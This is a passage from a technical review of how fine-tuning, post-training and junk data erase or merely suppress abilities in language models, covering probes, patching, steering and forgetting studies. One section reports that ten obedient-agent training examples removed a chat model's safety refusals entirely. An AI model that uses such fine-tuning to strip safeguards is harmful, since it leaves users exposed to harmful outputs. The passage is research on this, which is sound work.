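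Patching close to the output proves nothing. At the last layer, the damaged model would just print the baseline's answer.

The reverse patch, which puts the damaged model's activations into the baseline, is more useful for telling erasure from suppression. If the baseline then answers correctly, the damaged representation still contained what the later layers needed. With this patch, success at an early layer is weak evidence, because an activation from layer 2 contains little more than the question, and the baseline can work out the answer from that by itself. The later the layer at which the patch still works, the more of the computation the damaged model must have done.

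Swapping layers applies the same idea to weights. A hybrid made of the baseline's first 12 layers and the damaged model's remaining layers gives the same output as patching layer 12 at every token. Plantinga and colleagues used swaps to trace leftover German to the early layers of their speech network. A hybrid can sometimes also serve as a repair. If it works, the two sets of layers are compatible and the replaced layers contained a fault, but a hybrid can also fail just because two undamaged sets of layers are mismatched.

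### Steering along a direction

Steering tests whether a direction in a model's activations affects its behaviour. The experimenter adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs, changing *h* to *h* + *αv*, where *h* is the activation vector, *v* is the direction and *α* is the strength. The experimenter can also remove the direction by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it, which gives *h* − (*h·v*)*v* if *v* has length 1.

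Suppose that training on junk tweets had given Llama a direction in its activations that led it to answer without reasoning first. We could estimate that direction by averaging the activations just before answers without reasoning, doing the same for answers with reasoning, and subtracting one average from the other. If removing the direction restored both the reasoning and the right answers, with no retraining, the old ability must have survived the training on junk tweets. If only the reasoning came back, the direction would explain why the model skipped reasoning but not why it became less accurate. Researchers have used this method on persona directions, which track a character trait in a model's answers.

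A strong enough push in any direction will change what a model writes, so steering experiments need to compare the chosen direction with random directions of the same strength. A direction that passes this check may still have existed before the bad training. Showing that the tweets strengthened it also requires measuring it in the baseline and the control.

### Distance between weights

The distance between two checkpoints' weights, ‖*W_new* − *W_old*‖, is the easiest of these measurements to take but the hardest to interpret. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not what the network computes, while a small change in the readout can ruin an ability.

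Interpolation tests models along a straight line between two checkpoints, with weights (1 − *t*)*W_old* + *tW_new* for *t* from 0 to 1. If scores change smoothly along the line, the two checkpoints probably still solve the task in compatible ways. If models in the middle do much worse than those at either end, the two sets of weights don't combine well, which can happen even when both networks are good but their neurons are in different orders.

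Recovery along this line doesn't prove that the ability survived, because the model at *t* = 0 is the baseline and recovery is guaranteed whatever the bad training destroyed. Any test that uses information from the baseline has this weakness, including patches that insert its activations. The more information a test uses, the weaker its success is as evidence of what the damaged model had kept. Palit and colleagues' result is fairly convincing because they subtracted only one component from each table of weights, which is very little to restore so many facts from.

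### Drift that does no harm

Dingeto fitted probes to small language models and then continued training the models. Within 1,500 steps, the probes' performance had fallen almost to chance. A realignment map fitted without labels fully restored it in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss, and recovering the rest required some stretching and mixing of directions. CKA would therefore have shown a change, even though the information was fully recoverable. Dingeto also cites concurrent work by Duan that found the same decay and the same remedy in models with two and seven billion weights.

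The strongest evidence that representations can drift while behaviour stays steady comes from a code-writing model. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed OpenCoder-1.5B through two trillion tokens of pretraining. For each of 169 elements of the Python language, such as the word "for" at the start of a loop, Wilam identified the 5% of neurons that responded most to it. To measure how much these sets varied with the choice of test prompts, Wilam drew the prompts twice from the same design and compared the two sets of neurons within a single checkpoint. They overlapped by 84%, so only turnover beyond the other 16% counted as drift.

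Sixteen of the 169 elements have places where Python's grammar constrains the next token, and the model's error at those places stopped falling within the first 4% of training. Yet the neurons responsible for all 169 elements were still changing at the last checkpoint. Over 20,000 to 30,000 training steps near the end, turnover among these neurons, beyond what noise would explain, was still 30%.

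Wilam then removed neurons to test which ones the model relied on. At the end of training, removing the current set for an element lowered the probability of the right token by about a third more than removing a random set of the same size. Wilam couldn't distinguish the effect of removing the set identified at the 4% mark from that of removing random neurons. The model had come to use different neurons for the same task but performed it equally well, and probe accuracy was above 99% at the three checkpoints where Wilam ran probes.

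This result comes from one training run of one model, which was still learning other things, so we can't tell how much of the turnover was random drift. But comparing two late checkpoints neuron by neuron would have shown a large "persistent" change in the representation of a skill that had suffered no harm.

Bad data can also change a model's representations without changing its answer. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on clean data with copies fine-tuned on data containing deliberate errors. The representations differed even on test items for which both models gave the same prediction. The change did no harm on those items, but the models trained on bad data were worse overall. With 40% of the labels flipped in a task of classifying reviews as positive or negative, accuracy fell from 94.4% to 57.7% for Qwen2 0.5B and from 94.1% to 85.1%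 for Llama 2 7B.

Dingeto also describes training that pulled each activation towards a rough reconstruction of itself. Even newly trained probes then lost accuracy, which suggests that information had disappeared from that layer. The model still predicted text as well as before, so a layer can lose readable information without harming the behaviour being measured.

Readable information can fade quickly when nothing maintains it. Dingeto gave a 160-million-weight model an extra training objective that kept 64 chosen words readable, and a fresh probe could then identify the word 99% of the time. After 250 steps of ordinary training without that objective, accuracy was 32%. After 2,000 steps it was 17%, close to the 14% for a model that had never had the objective. A control run on fresh text from the original source had the same effect as training on a different collection, so the change of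 text did not cause the loss.

### When more drift goes with more loss

Drift and damage were still related in the experiments with noisy data. Flipped labels did the most harm and generally changed the representations most. When items' predictions changed, their representations had mostly moved further than those of items whose predictions stayed the same.

In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) found a similar link when they trained language models to recover from errors planted in the models' reasoning. In one version of the training, the model learned from its own corrections, and in another it learned from those of GPT-5, a stronger model. Training on GPT-5's corrections moved the representations further and reduced accuracy more on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

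The link rests on only a few training methods, and Li and colleagues' measure of drift can't show what was lost. They averaged the activations over a fixed set of questions, reduced the averages to two dimensions and measured how far the centre had moved. The centre would move a long way if the same constant were added to every activation, even though all the differences between questions would remain. It might not move at all if those differences disappeared.

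The drift and the loss of ability also likely share a cause. The model had given GPT-5's corrections a low probability, so learning to produce them probably required larger changes to the weights. Large weight changes tend to move representations and disturb old abilities, whether or not the movement causes the disturbance. Large drift is therefore a good reason to test a model more thoroughly, but showing that it caused the loss would require reversing that particular change and checking whether the ability returned.

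### A test for the tweet-trained models

The experiment on tweets is small enough to repeat with these tools. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, set out a general recipe for such comparisons: return to a saved checkpoint, change only the documents under suspicion, and repeat the training with everything else the same. For Llama 3 8B, this means saving the following checkpoints:

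- the baseline after instruction tuning
- a copy trained on viral tweets and a copy trained on the control tweets, each saved before and after the same instruction tuning
- both copies after the same repair training, with several checkpoints saved along the way.

The repaired control is the model that Xing and colleagues' study lacked. Each copy needs at least three runs with different random seeds, to show how much runs on the same data differ. Wilam found that sets of neurons look more stable when the checkpoints are closer together, and this alone made twelve of the Python elements seem to settle when they hadn't. All comparisons should therefore span the same number of training steps.

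Checkpoints saved midway through the repair are useful because a difference measured at one moment may be only a delay. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) removed the training samples that contributed most to forming certain attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring in information from earlier words. The heads formed more slowly or were temporarily weaker, but eventually reached comparable scores.

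The comparison should focus on questions that the repaired control answers correctly and the repaired junk model gets wrong. Some of these differences will be due to chance, so one pair of runs should be used to choose the questions and the other runs to take the measurements. Questions that both models answer correctly are also useful, because they show how much drift is harmless.

We would first use CKA to find the layers where the two repaired models differ more than two runs of the control do. At those layers, we would train probes to tell whether a proposed answer to a science question is right, using questions that aren't in the test. For RULER, the long-text test, we would train the probe to detect the hidden piece of information. We would try each probe in three ways: as fitted to the baseline, after realignment, and trained afresh on the model in question.

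We would next run the reverse patch, which puts the repaired junk model's activations into the repaired control after a realignment fitted on unrelated text. To look for an added structure, we would subtract the two models' average activations on unrelated text, as Minder and colleagues did, and use a crosscoder to suggest further directions. We would then remove each candidate direction from the junk model and check whether this raises its score more than removing random directions does.

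The last measurement is relearning. Both repaired models would train briefly on worked solutions in some school subjects, say physics and chemistry, and then take tests in biology and geology. The results would point to different accounts:

| Measurement in the repaired junk model | Erasure | Suppression | Added structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh probes for the right answer | Worse than in the repaired control at every layer | About as good as in the control | About as good, at least in the layers before the structure acts |
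| Its activations, patched into the control | The control now fails the same questions | The control still answers correctly, even with patches from late layers | The control answers correctly until the patched layer is one where the structure has acted |
| Removing a candidate direction | No better than removing a random one | Little or no gain | Much of the lost score returns at once |
| Brief training on physics and chemistry | Biology and geology stay poor | Biology and geology recover too | Scores recover on similar prompts, but the old fault may return on different ones |

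A difference counts only if it is larger than the differences between seeds and does not also appear when the repaired control replaces the junk model in the same measurement.

The test results may differ from one effect to another, because there are hints in the existing scores that the model's ability is suppressed on long texts and that an added habit causes the missing reasoning. Erasure is most plausible for the loss on direct answers, which is the smallest effect and so the hardest to measure.

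If fresh probes fail but the model's biology answers recover after training on physics and chemistry, the knowledge was probably still there in a form that a linear probe can't detect, and the relearning result should count for more than the probe result. If the probes succeed but nothing restores the answers, we would know that the information is present but not whether the model could use it again.

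## Forgetting after fine-tuning: what disappears from behaviour and what remains inside

Researchers have run several of these tests on a simpler kind of loss, in which a network learns something new and can no longer do something it did before. This can happen even when the new data is good. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to the problem in 1989, and it became known as catastrophic forgetting because the loss is abrupt. Researchers usually measure it by the drop in accuracy on the old task, which could result from either erasure or suppression.

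Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, measured forgetting in image classifiers' behaviour separately from forgetting in their internal representations. They trained a network on a large general collection of photographs, then on indoor scenes, birds and flowers in turn. After each stage they tested it on the original collection, using both the old output layer and a newly trained linear probe. Accuracy fell heavily with the old output layer but much less with the probe. Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes did about as well on the probe test as methods designed to prevent forgetting. Wider and deeper networks also kept more of what they had learned, which the usual accuracy scores did not clearly show.

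Like other probe results, this doesn't show that the network itself could still use the information. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) came closer to showing this for language models. Palit and colleagues report that Kotha's team restored lost abilities just by changing the prompt.

### A hundred thousand invented people

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) began with a loss of safety behaviour that seemed too fast to be real forgetting. Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, which had extensive safety training, scored 100% for safety on AdvBench. After training on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent, it scored 0%. The team then trained it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals written by the original model, and its score returned to about 99%.

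Ten targeted examples did more here than 50,000 general ones did for the tweet-trained Llama, though the damage was different. The result is weak evidence that knowledge survived, because a model that had only learned to refuse everything would also score 100%.

The team's main experiment avoids this problem. They invented 200,000 people and gave each a birthday, a birth city, a university, a subject, an employer and an employer's city. They trained a new language model on statements about 100,000 of them, then taught it to answer questions about the same people. This second stage contained no new facts, so the model only had to learn to answer questions using facts it had already learned. Finally, they trained it on the same kinds of questions about 20,000 new people.

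Within the first 150 steps of that last stage, accuracy on the people from earlier training fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. It later rose slowly to about 20%.

At points throughout the training, the team took a copy of the model, trained it for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The facts were random, so practising some answers couldn't teach the model the others, and a model that had lost the facts should have scored close to zero. The copies scored nearly 100% during the first 150 steps and 96% at the end of the last stage. This test was slightly stricter than the one that showed the collapse, because it required the whole answer to be right, not just the first token. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They say the model keeps the knowledge but loses its "task alignment", meaning its ability to apply what it knows to the task.

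This is suppression as defined earlier, and the evidence for it is strong. The repair was fairly large, since it used half of all the old questions, but practising those could not have taught the network the answers to the other half. The missing 4% suggests that the network had really begun to lose some facts.

### What the first 150 steps changed

Zheng and colleagues measured the angles between the directions in which different stretches of training moved the weights. An angle near zero means that two stretches changed the weights along the same directions, and one near 90 degrees means that the changes had almost nothing in common. The first 150 steps on the new people moved the weights along nearly the same directions as the earlier question training, and mostly undid that training's changes. The later steps moved them along very different directions, especially in the bottom layers,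 nearest the input.

The team argues that changes at right angles to the old weights needn't destroy anything. Suppose a layer computes *Y* = *WX*, and training adds a change Δ*W* for which *Wᵀ*Δ*W* = 0. The output then changes by Δ*Y* = Δ*WX*, and

*Yᵀ*Δ*Y* = *XᵀWᵀ*Δ*WX* = 0

The change in the output is therefore at right angles to everything the layer produced before, so the old pattern is still there with something added to it. Later layers can still produce errors because they receive both the old pattern and the addition. For a stack of *L* layers, the shift in the final output is at most *L*ε(1 + δ)^(*L*−1) times the size of the input, where δ limits the size of each layer's weights and ε limits how much training changes them. This limit is smaller when fewer layers change.

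The proof applies to a stack of purely linear layers without attention, and the trained model came close to meeting its assumption mainly in the bottom layers. Also, the steps that wiped out the old answers moved the weights along the old directions, and the nearly orthogonal steps came afterwards. So the argument helps explain why the facts survived a long training run, but it doesn't explain the collapse very well.

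It did suggest a remedy, which was to freeze the bottom layers while the model learned about the new people:

| Training on the new people | Old people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Best existing method that used no old data | 22.6% | 99.4% |
| Bottom seven layers frozen, training stopped early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| A fifth of the old questions mixed in | 76.9% | 99.9% |

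The second row leaves out settings that brought accuracy on the new people below 99%. Freezing quadrupled the score, but the model still failed on more than half of the old questions. Mixing in old questions worked much better.

Freezing layers also hinders learning. After training on the ten obedient-agent examples, Llama 2 complied with 1.2% of harmful requests if its bottom six layers had been frozen, compared with 99.8% if they had not. But when the team taught Llama 3 8B a series of corrected facts, freezing six layers reduced the success rate from 62% to 51%. Freezing just one layer after the first batch of facts raised it to 71%.

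A follow-up paper, *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025), claims to recognise spurious forgetting automatically during training. However, its method counts any large change in the representations as true forgetting, even a harmless rotation.

### Old answers that return without practice

Zheng and colleagues used old questions to recover the old answers. Palit and colleagues found a case in which training on new facts alone recovered them.

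They too used invented people. For each attribute, such as hometown, they split the possible answers at random into two halves. The 2,000 people in group A had answers from one half, and the 2,000 in group B had answers from the other. After a small language model had learned all of these facts together, they fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half. Recall of group A collapsed. It partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, even though group A never appeared in the training again, and then slowly declined. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of group A declined slowly without first collapsing and recovering.

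At the lowest point, the model recalled 12% of the facts about group A. But for 86% of those facts, it still ranked the right answer above all the other answers in group A's half. Suppose a model scores Boston 6, Denver 3 and Osaka 1 as Anna's hometown, and is then fine-tuned on new people who all come from Asia. Fine-tuning might raise every Asian city's score by 7, no matter whom the question is about. Osaka now has the highest score, 8, but Boston is still ahead of Denver. A bias that applies to everybody hides Anna's hometown, which the model hasn't mixed up with anyone else's.

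The result depends heavily on when the model is tested. The lowest point came between step 34 and step 100, depending on the learning rate and the amount of data per step, but always when the model recalled between 36% and 44% of the new facts. A developer who tested the model then would have thought that nearly everything about group A was gone.

To explain the collapse, the team built a much smaller network that stores facts as pairs of keys and answers. The key of fact *i*, which stands for the question, is

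*k_i* = √α μ + √(1 − α) *e_i*

Here μ is what all the questions have in common, *e_i* is what is peculiar to this one, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much they share. A training step on a new fact also moves the hidden state of every old fact, in proportion to the overlap between their keys, which is about α. When we add up the effects of all the new facts, the hidden state *h_a* of an old fact changes at the rate

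d*h_a*/d*t* ≈ −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error signal of the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact we are looking at, so all the old facts move together. By contrast, what is peculiar to one new fact affects that fact's own hidden state with a weight of only 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of new facts. With α = 0.5 and 128 new facts, the standard values in the small network, the common part has 64 times the weight. The network therefore learns which half the new answers come from long before it learns who has which answer.

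The recovery depends on normalization, a step in which the network rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. As the common shift grows, rescaling shrinks whatever is peculiar to each fact. That reduces the error at first, because for the new people the peculiar part still points to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the right ones, shrinking them does harm, so training reverses the shift. The team derives an approximate equation for *s*, the length of the shift:

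d*s*/d*t* = α√*d* · σ(σγ_sh − *s*γ_ind) / (*s*² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here *d* is the number of hidden units, and σ is the length of the part unique to each new fact. γ_sh and γ_ind measure how much the shared direction and the unique parts, respectively, favour the right new answers. The shift grows at the start because γ_sh is positive and γ_ind is negative, then shrinks later, when γ_sh is close to zero and γ_ind is positive. Without normalization, the γ_ind term disappears, and the collapse was permanent in the simulations.

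Small changes specific to each old fact also build up, with nothing to reverse them, and cause the slow decline at the end. The distinction matters for repair because practising some old facts protects the rest from being hidden but does little against the slow decline. In a test with the small network, mixing 16 of its 128 old facts into the fine-tuning raised the lowest recall of the other old facts from 17% to 50%, but their final recall only from 54% to 62%.

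### When continued training doesn't help

Palit and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in OLMo 2 1B, the pretrained language model whose lost facts they recovered by subtracting one component of each weight change. They tracked 422 old facts. The new facts were about invented people with random employers, cities and languages in one run, and about real products and their manufacturers in another.

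| New facts | Old facts recalled at the start | After 80 steps | After 400 steps | After 400 steps, strongest component of each weight change subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 87% | 28% | 38% | 70% |
| Real products | 87% | 73% | 55% | 79% |

Old facts began to return by themselves only in the run with invented people. In the other run they kept declining, even after the model had learned every new fact. The researchers' explanation is that the type of product is a clue to the type of manufacturer, so the shared direction stays useful for guessing the new answers and training never reverses it. But the last column shows that most of the old facts in this run were hidden too.

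Most real training text is probably more like the products. Viral tweets share a tone and style that help to predict the next word throughout training, so further training on them would not push the model to undo the shift they cause. Palit and colleagues describe their small network as deliberately extreme and also expect recovery to be weaker on real data. They tested only one pretrained model, and their two sets of new facts differ in other ways.

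Before the collapse, recall of the old facts rose from 87% to about 93%. For every fact it gained, the model had already ranked the right answer first among the possible answers, but it had ranked a continuation that wasn't an answer even higher. Training on documents that state facts corrected this. Recall can therefore rise above the baseline without any new knowledge, so a higher score after an apparent repair may not mean that knowledge was restored.

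### A language whose rules are known

Isolated facts don't build on one another the way the rules of grammar or arithmetic do, so Luo and colleagues studied the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial language with several levels of rules.

Every text in this language starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces it with a pair of symbols from the level below, and each of those is replaced in the same way, until after four rounds there are 16 symbols, which are the text's tokens. Each level has 24 symbols, and in the main experiment each symbol can be replaced by any of six pairs, which are therefore synonyms. No two symbols share a pair, so a text can be traced back to its starting symbol in only one way. Each text takes 15 replacements, so there are 24 × 6¹⁵ possible texts, about 11 trillion. That is too many for a network to memorise, so it has to learn the rules.

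The team trained a small network on this language for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol and continued training for up to ten million steps on texts that used only the other three. Nothing in the new texts contradicted or penalised the deleted rules.

Luo and colleagues tested separately whether a network still used deleted rules and whether it could still interpret them. The two can differ, as when someone who moves from London to New York soon stops saying "lift" but still understands the word many years later. To measure use, they had the network generate texts and counted how often a deleted rule appeared. To measure interpretation, they gave it texts whose earlier parts used deleted rules but whose last token followed from rules they had kept. The network could predict that token well only if it interpreted the earlier parts correctly.

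They also replaced one pair in a text with a deleted synonym and compared the hidden states from which the network predicts the next token. The similarity stays near 1 as long as the network treats the synonyms as the same. As a further check, they trained linear probes to identify the symbol behind a pair, using only texts with the remaining rules, and tested the probes on texts with deleted rules. The probes succeed only if the network represents the deleted rules in the same way as their synonyms.

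Early in fine-tuning, the network's own use of the deleted rules fell from half to almost nothing, but it could still interpret them and its hidden states had hardly changed. It lost that ability after orders of magnitude more training, at about the same time as its hidden states changed substantially.

Between those two points, prompting did not make the network use the deleted rules again. When the first half of a text contained them, the network usually read that half correctly, then continued the text using the remaining rules. Kotha and colleagues did recover abilities with a different prompt, but this result means that failing to recover an ability that way is not evidence that it was erased.

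### What sets the two speeds

For a rule at level ℓ, counted from the bottom, the time until the network stops using it is roughly

*t*_fast ∝ *k*^(ℓ/2) / η

where *k* is the number of rules left for each symbol and η is the learning rate. With three rules left, each level takes about 1.7 times as long as the one below. When the network first learned the language, each level from the third up took about six times as long as the one below. Luo and colleagues put the difference down to the network's existing representations. Fine-tuning can use them as they are, whereas pretraining had to build them.

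The formula comes from comparing next-token predictions based on the old and new texts. Deleting a higher-level rule changes the prediction for any single token less, so training pushes the model less strongly to stop using that rule. This argument strictly holds only for the lowest level. The formula fits the measurements at the other levels, but the team says that the reason is still an open problem.

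The slow loss depends on the learning rate in a different way:

*t*_slow ∝ 1 / η²

The training method, Adam, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, η, at every step. If the steps all point the same way, a weight moves about η*t* in *t* steps. If their directions are random, most of them cancel out, and it moves only about η√*t*. Moving a distance *D* therefore takes about *D*/η steps in the first case and (*D*/η)² in the second. With a learning rate ten times lower, a rule should take ten times as many steps to disappear from the network's behaviour and a hundred times as many to disappear from its internal representations. Luo and colleagues tried three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest, and the curves lined up as these formulas predict.

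They conclude that the slow loss comes from noise, meaning random differences between batches of training texts. On this view, the weights drift where the training no longer uses them because nothing keeps them at their old values, rather than because the new texts directly push them away from the old representations.

A further experiment supports this. The team changed the training so that it stopped lowering a token's probability once that probability was low enough. The deleted rules then stopped becoming rarer, but the representations decayed on exactly the same schedule as before. Pulling the weights weakly towards their pretrained values delayed the decay, and a stronger pull prevented it, although the network still stopped using the rules. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls all weights towards zero, made the representations decay sooner when it was strong enough.

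Palit and colleagues explain the slow forgetting differently. In their small network, each old fact's answer drifts towards the answers of the new facts that most resemble it, and the drift slows as the errors on the new facts disappear. Noise, by contrast, continues as long as training does. Both explanations could be right for their own data. Although a model can learn 500 facts perfectly, it can never predict the next word of ordinary text perfectly, so the batches keep changing its weights. For language models trained on large amounts of text, I expect noise to matter more.

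### Relearning, and a test with real languages

After the network had stopped using the deleted rules, Luo and colleagues retrained copies of it on the full language. Copies from before the slow loss relearned the rules of the upper three levels much faster than a new network learned them. Copies from the very end had this advantage only for the top level and were slower than a new network on the other three.

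Relearning had begun to take longer well before that, while probes could still decode the deleted rules almost perfectly. The longer the fine-tuning lasted, the less likely the network was to use those rules, and the more training it took to reverse this. Slow relearning can therefore indicate strong suppression. This comparison comes from a single run.

Even the slow loss can happen within a short fine-tuning run. In the experiment with English and French text, which used a model with 34 million weights, copies from step 100 of fine-tuning recovered their French almost immediately. Copies from step 1,000, which is only 1% of the length of pretraining, took nearly as long to relearn French as a model that had never seen it took to learn it.

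By the end of fine-tuning, a coherent French passage was barely more useful to the model for predicting what came next than a jumble of unrelated French sentences. Tests with English and Turkish gave similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on the two languages being closely related. However, the team ran each fine-tuning only once and reports testing the 1/η² law only for the artificial language.

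The evidence is thinner for larger models. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two code-writing models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, on Python programs that all used the same style of indentation or text formatting. They found a similar separation only "in limited cases".

### From facts and rules to reasoning

The invented biographies make a clean test because the facts are unconnected. The same recovery test would prove much less about reasoning, because a model that practises on half of a set of mathematics problems may learn how to solve the other half. We would have to compare how quickly it relearns with how quickly a similar model learns to reason in this way for the first time.

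The rules of the artificial language are closer to reasoning, since a network has to combine them and apply them to texts it has never seen. But the network reads a text in a single pass through its layers, whereas a language model that reasons writes down intermediate steps and builds on them. A habit such as skipping these steps can stop the language model from using knowledge that is still intact. Small losses of knowledge also compound over several steps. Losing 4% of its facts hardly shows when a model answers one question at a time, but if an answer needs ten facts in a row, the model will have all ten only about two times in three (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66).

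The data also differ, because deleting rules takes something away from the training texts, whereas junk text also adds patterns of its own. In the version that most resembles training on bad data, Luo and colleagues replaced all the rules at one level with new ones. The network lost some of its ability to use the language and slowly learned the new version, but they tested it only with the new rules, so the result doesn't show how much of the old rules it retained.

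### What this predicts for bad data

None of these experiments used junk text, so what follows is an inference from them.

If damage from bad data follows the same two timescales, short exposure should mostly cause suppression. Test scores would drop quickly, but suitable repair training should restore them. With longer exposure, the model might become harder and harder to repair while its scores hardly got any worse, so a developer who watched only the scores would miss the change.

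The tweet experiment looks like short exposure, since three passes over 1.22 million tokens come to about 3.7 million. In the bilingual experiment, the model trained on 3.3 million tokens in the first hundred steps, at six times the tweet experiment's learning rate, and its French was still easy to recover. The models are too different for this comparison to be more than a hint, but if it's right, Llama's poor recovery in reasoning points to unsuitable repair data or a competing habit rather than erasure.

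The biography experiment fits as well. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned their model for 62,500 steps and it lost only about 4% of the old facts, while the bilingual model lost its French within a thousand steps. But their learning rate started at a twelfth of the one in the bilingual experiment. If the slow loss depends on the square of the learning rate, their 62,500 steps are equivalent to no more than about 430 steps in the bilingual experiment.

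The tweet study's comparison of learning rates is consistent with every account of the damage. Also training the model at a tenth of the learning rate for ten times as many steps would help distinguish between them. Suppression should then be as strong as before, but the slow loss should progress only as far as it did in the first tenth of the original run.

Noise doesn't depend on data quality, so it should wear away an unused ability in the control model too. A lasting difference between the junk-trained model and its control would therefore need another explanation, such as control texts that exercise the ability while the junk doesn't. Junk that contains bad reasoning could also push the weights behind the ability in the same direction at every step, and the damage might then become hard to reverse much sooner than the 1/η² law suggests.

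## Knowledge that is represented but misread, and repair by editing weights

Ordinary post-training (instruction tuning and the later stages that turn a pretrained language model into an assistant) can also make a model worse at things it could do before. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied six open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion weights, comparing the information in their activations with their answers before and after post-training.

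For most of the questions, each model read a German text and had to decide whether a human or an AI had written it. The texts were short chat messages, newspaper segments and summaries of textbook chapters. The models also judged whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true.

### Probes against answers

Many of the models gave the same answer to nearly every text, so counting right answers would have shown little. Laubrock instead recorded how much more probable the model made "AI" than "human" as its next word, and measured how well this preference sorted the texts:

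d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

AUC is the chance that the model prefers the answer "AI" more strongly for a random AI text than for a random human text, and z converts that chance into standard deviations on a bell curve. An AUC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, which is equivalent to guessing. An AUC of 0.76 gives about 1, and 0.24 gives about −1. A negative d′ means that the model tends to prefer "AI" more strongly for human texts than for AI texts. A general bias towards one answer can't cause this, because it shifts the preference for all texts alike.

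Linear probes two thirds of the way through the networks had a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. The models' own answers mostly had a d′ near zero, and many had a negative one. Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers in 14 of 18 comparisons with the same prompt, by 0.34 on average. The clearest loss was in Gemma 3 12B, whose d′ on the summaries fell from 1.64 to 0.68. Individual results often changed with the wording of the question, but the average decline was similar across three wordings.

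Simple word counts separated the texts as well as the probes did, which weakens the probes as evidence that the model had learned what AI writing looks like. The activations may contain little more than the wording of the text, and someone with labelled examples can work out which words to look for even if the model never learned the distinction.

The negated statements are a better test, because nobody can tell from the wording alone whether Bokaro is in China. On these statements, post-training also had the opposite effect, correcting answers that some base models got wrong. The highest possible d′ in this test was 4.54.

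| Model | Probe, before / after post-training | Answers, before / after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 / 4.54 | 0.80 / 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 / 4.54 | −0.88 / 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 / 4.34 | 0.06 / 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 / 4.54 | 1.97 / 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 / 4.54 | 4.54 / 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 / 4.31 | 4.54 / 3.80 |

The Gemma base models gave only about a fifth of their probability to the words "True" and "False", so their early scores are less reliable. But the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus clearly had the right answer in their activations and still answered "False" almost every time.

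A probe trained on statements without negation suggests why. In both base models, it scored false negated statements higher than true ones, because it detected whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". After instruction tuning, the same probe scored the true ones higher.

### Where the answers go wrong

A language model's activations at each token can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones. When the question follows the text, information about the text has to pass through the tokens of the question and answer cue ("Answer:") to reach the answer. Laubrock could therefore test separately for changes from post-training in the activations at the text and in those after it.

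Apertus is a good example, because instruction tuning lowered its d′ on the summaries from 0.43 to −0.04. The table shows what happened when Laubrock swapped activations between the two versions at layer 16 of 32:

| Model answering | No swap | Other version's activations at the text | Other version's activations after the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |
| Base | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |

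Swapping the text's activations made almost no difference, but swapping the activations after the text restored the tuned model's judgment and ruined the base model's. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

By layer 16, though, the later tokens have already used information from the text in the layers below, so this swap can't show that the text's representation is unchanged. Swaps at lower layers showed that it had changed in some cases. In Apertus, copying the tuned model's text activations into the base model at layers 2 to 12 reproduced 22 to 46% of the drop. In OLMo 2, it reproduced none of the drop. But on the negated statements, OLMo 2's statement activations at layer 12 alone reproduced 82% of the improvement.

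After post-training, some information also became harder to read at the last token, where the answer forms. Newly trained probes there did worse in four of the six model families on at least one set of texts. The biggest drop was 0.90, for Gemma 3 4B on the summaries. "Represented but misread" is a fair description of the main pattern, but post-training also changed the representation in some models.

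### What the hybrid models recovered

Both versions of Apertus come from the same pretrained weights, so their layers can be combined. Laubrock built a hybrid from the first eight layers of the base model and the remaining 24 of the tuned one. Its d′ on the summaries was 0.59, at least as good as the base model's 0.43. The opposite hybrid, with eight tuned layers followed by 24 base layers, scored −0.50. In OLMo 2, replacing the tuned model's first 16 layers with base layers raised d′ from −0.50 to −0.01, slightly above the base model's −0.12.

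A faulty readout can come from early layers because the tokens after the text draw on that text at every layer. The readout therefore begins near the bottom of the network and runs alongside the processing of the text. For negated statements, the weights responsible for the improvement were mostly in layers 9 to 16.

One hybrid in Apertus, with a single tuned layer under 31 base layers, had a d′ of 0.73, better than either original model, so its gain can't be the recovery of a lost ability. The models' judgments of the summaries were close to guessing, so small disturbances could easily have changed how they ranked the texts. On factual statements, which both versions judged well, the hybrids stayed close to the originals. Laubrock didn't test whether they still follow instructions, so the hybrids help locate the fault but aren't yet a usable repair.

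### Available but not accessible

Laubrock describes such knowledge with a distinction that the psychologists Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone drew in 1966. Information in memory is available if it is still stored, and accessible if the person can retrieve it with the cues they have. Someone who can't remember that "sparrow" was on a list may remember it when told that the list included birds. Erasure makes information unavailable, while suppression leaves it available but inaccessible. Accessibility depends on the cue, so a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another.

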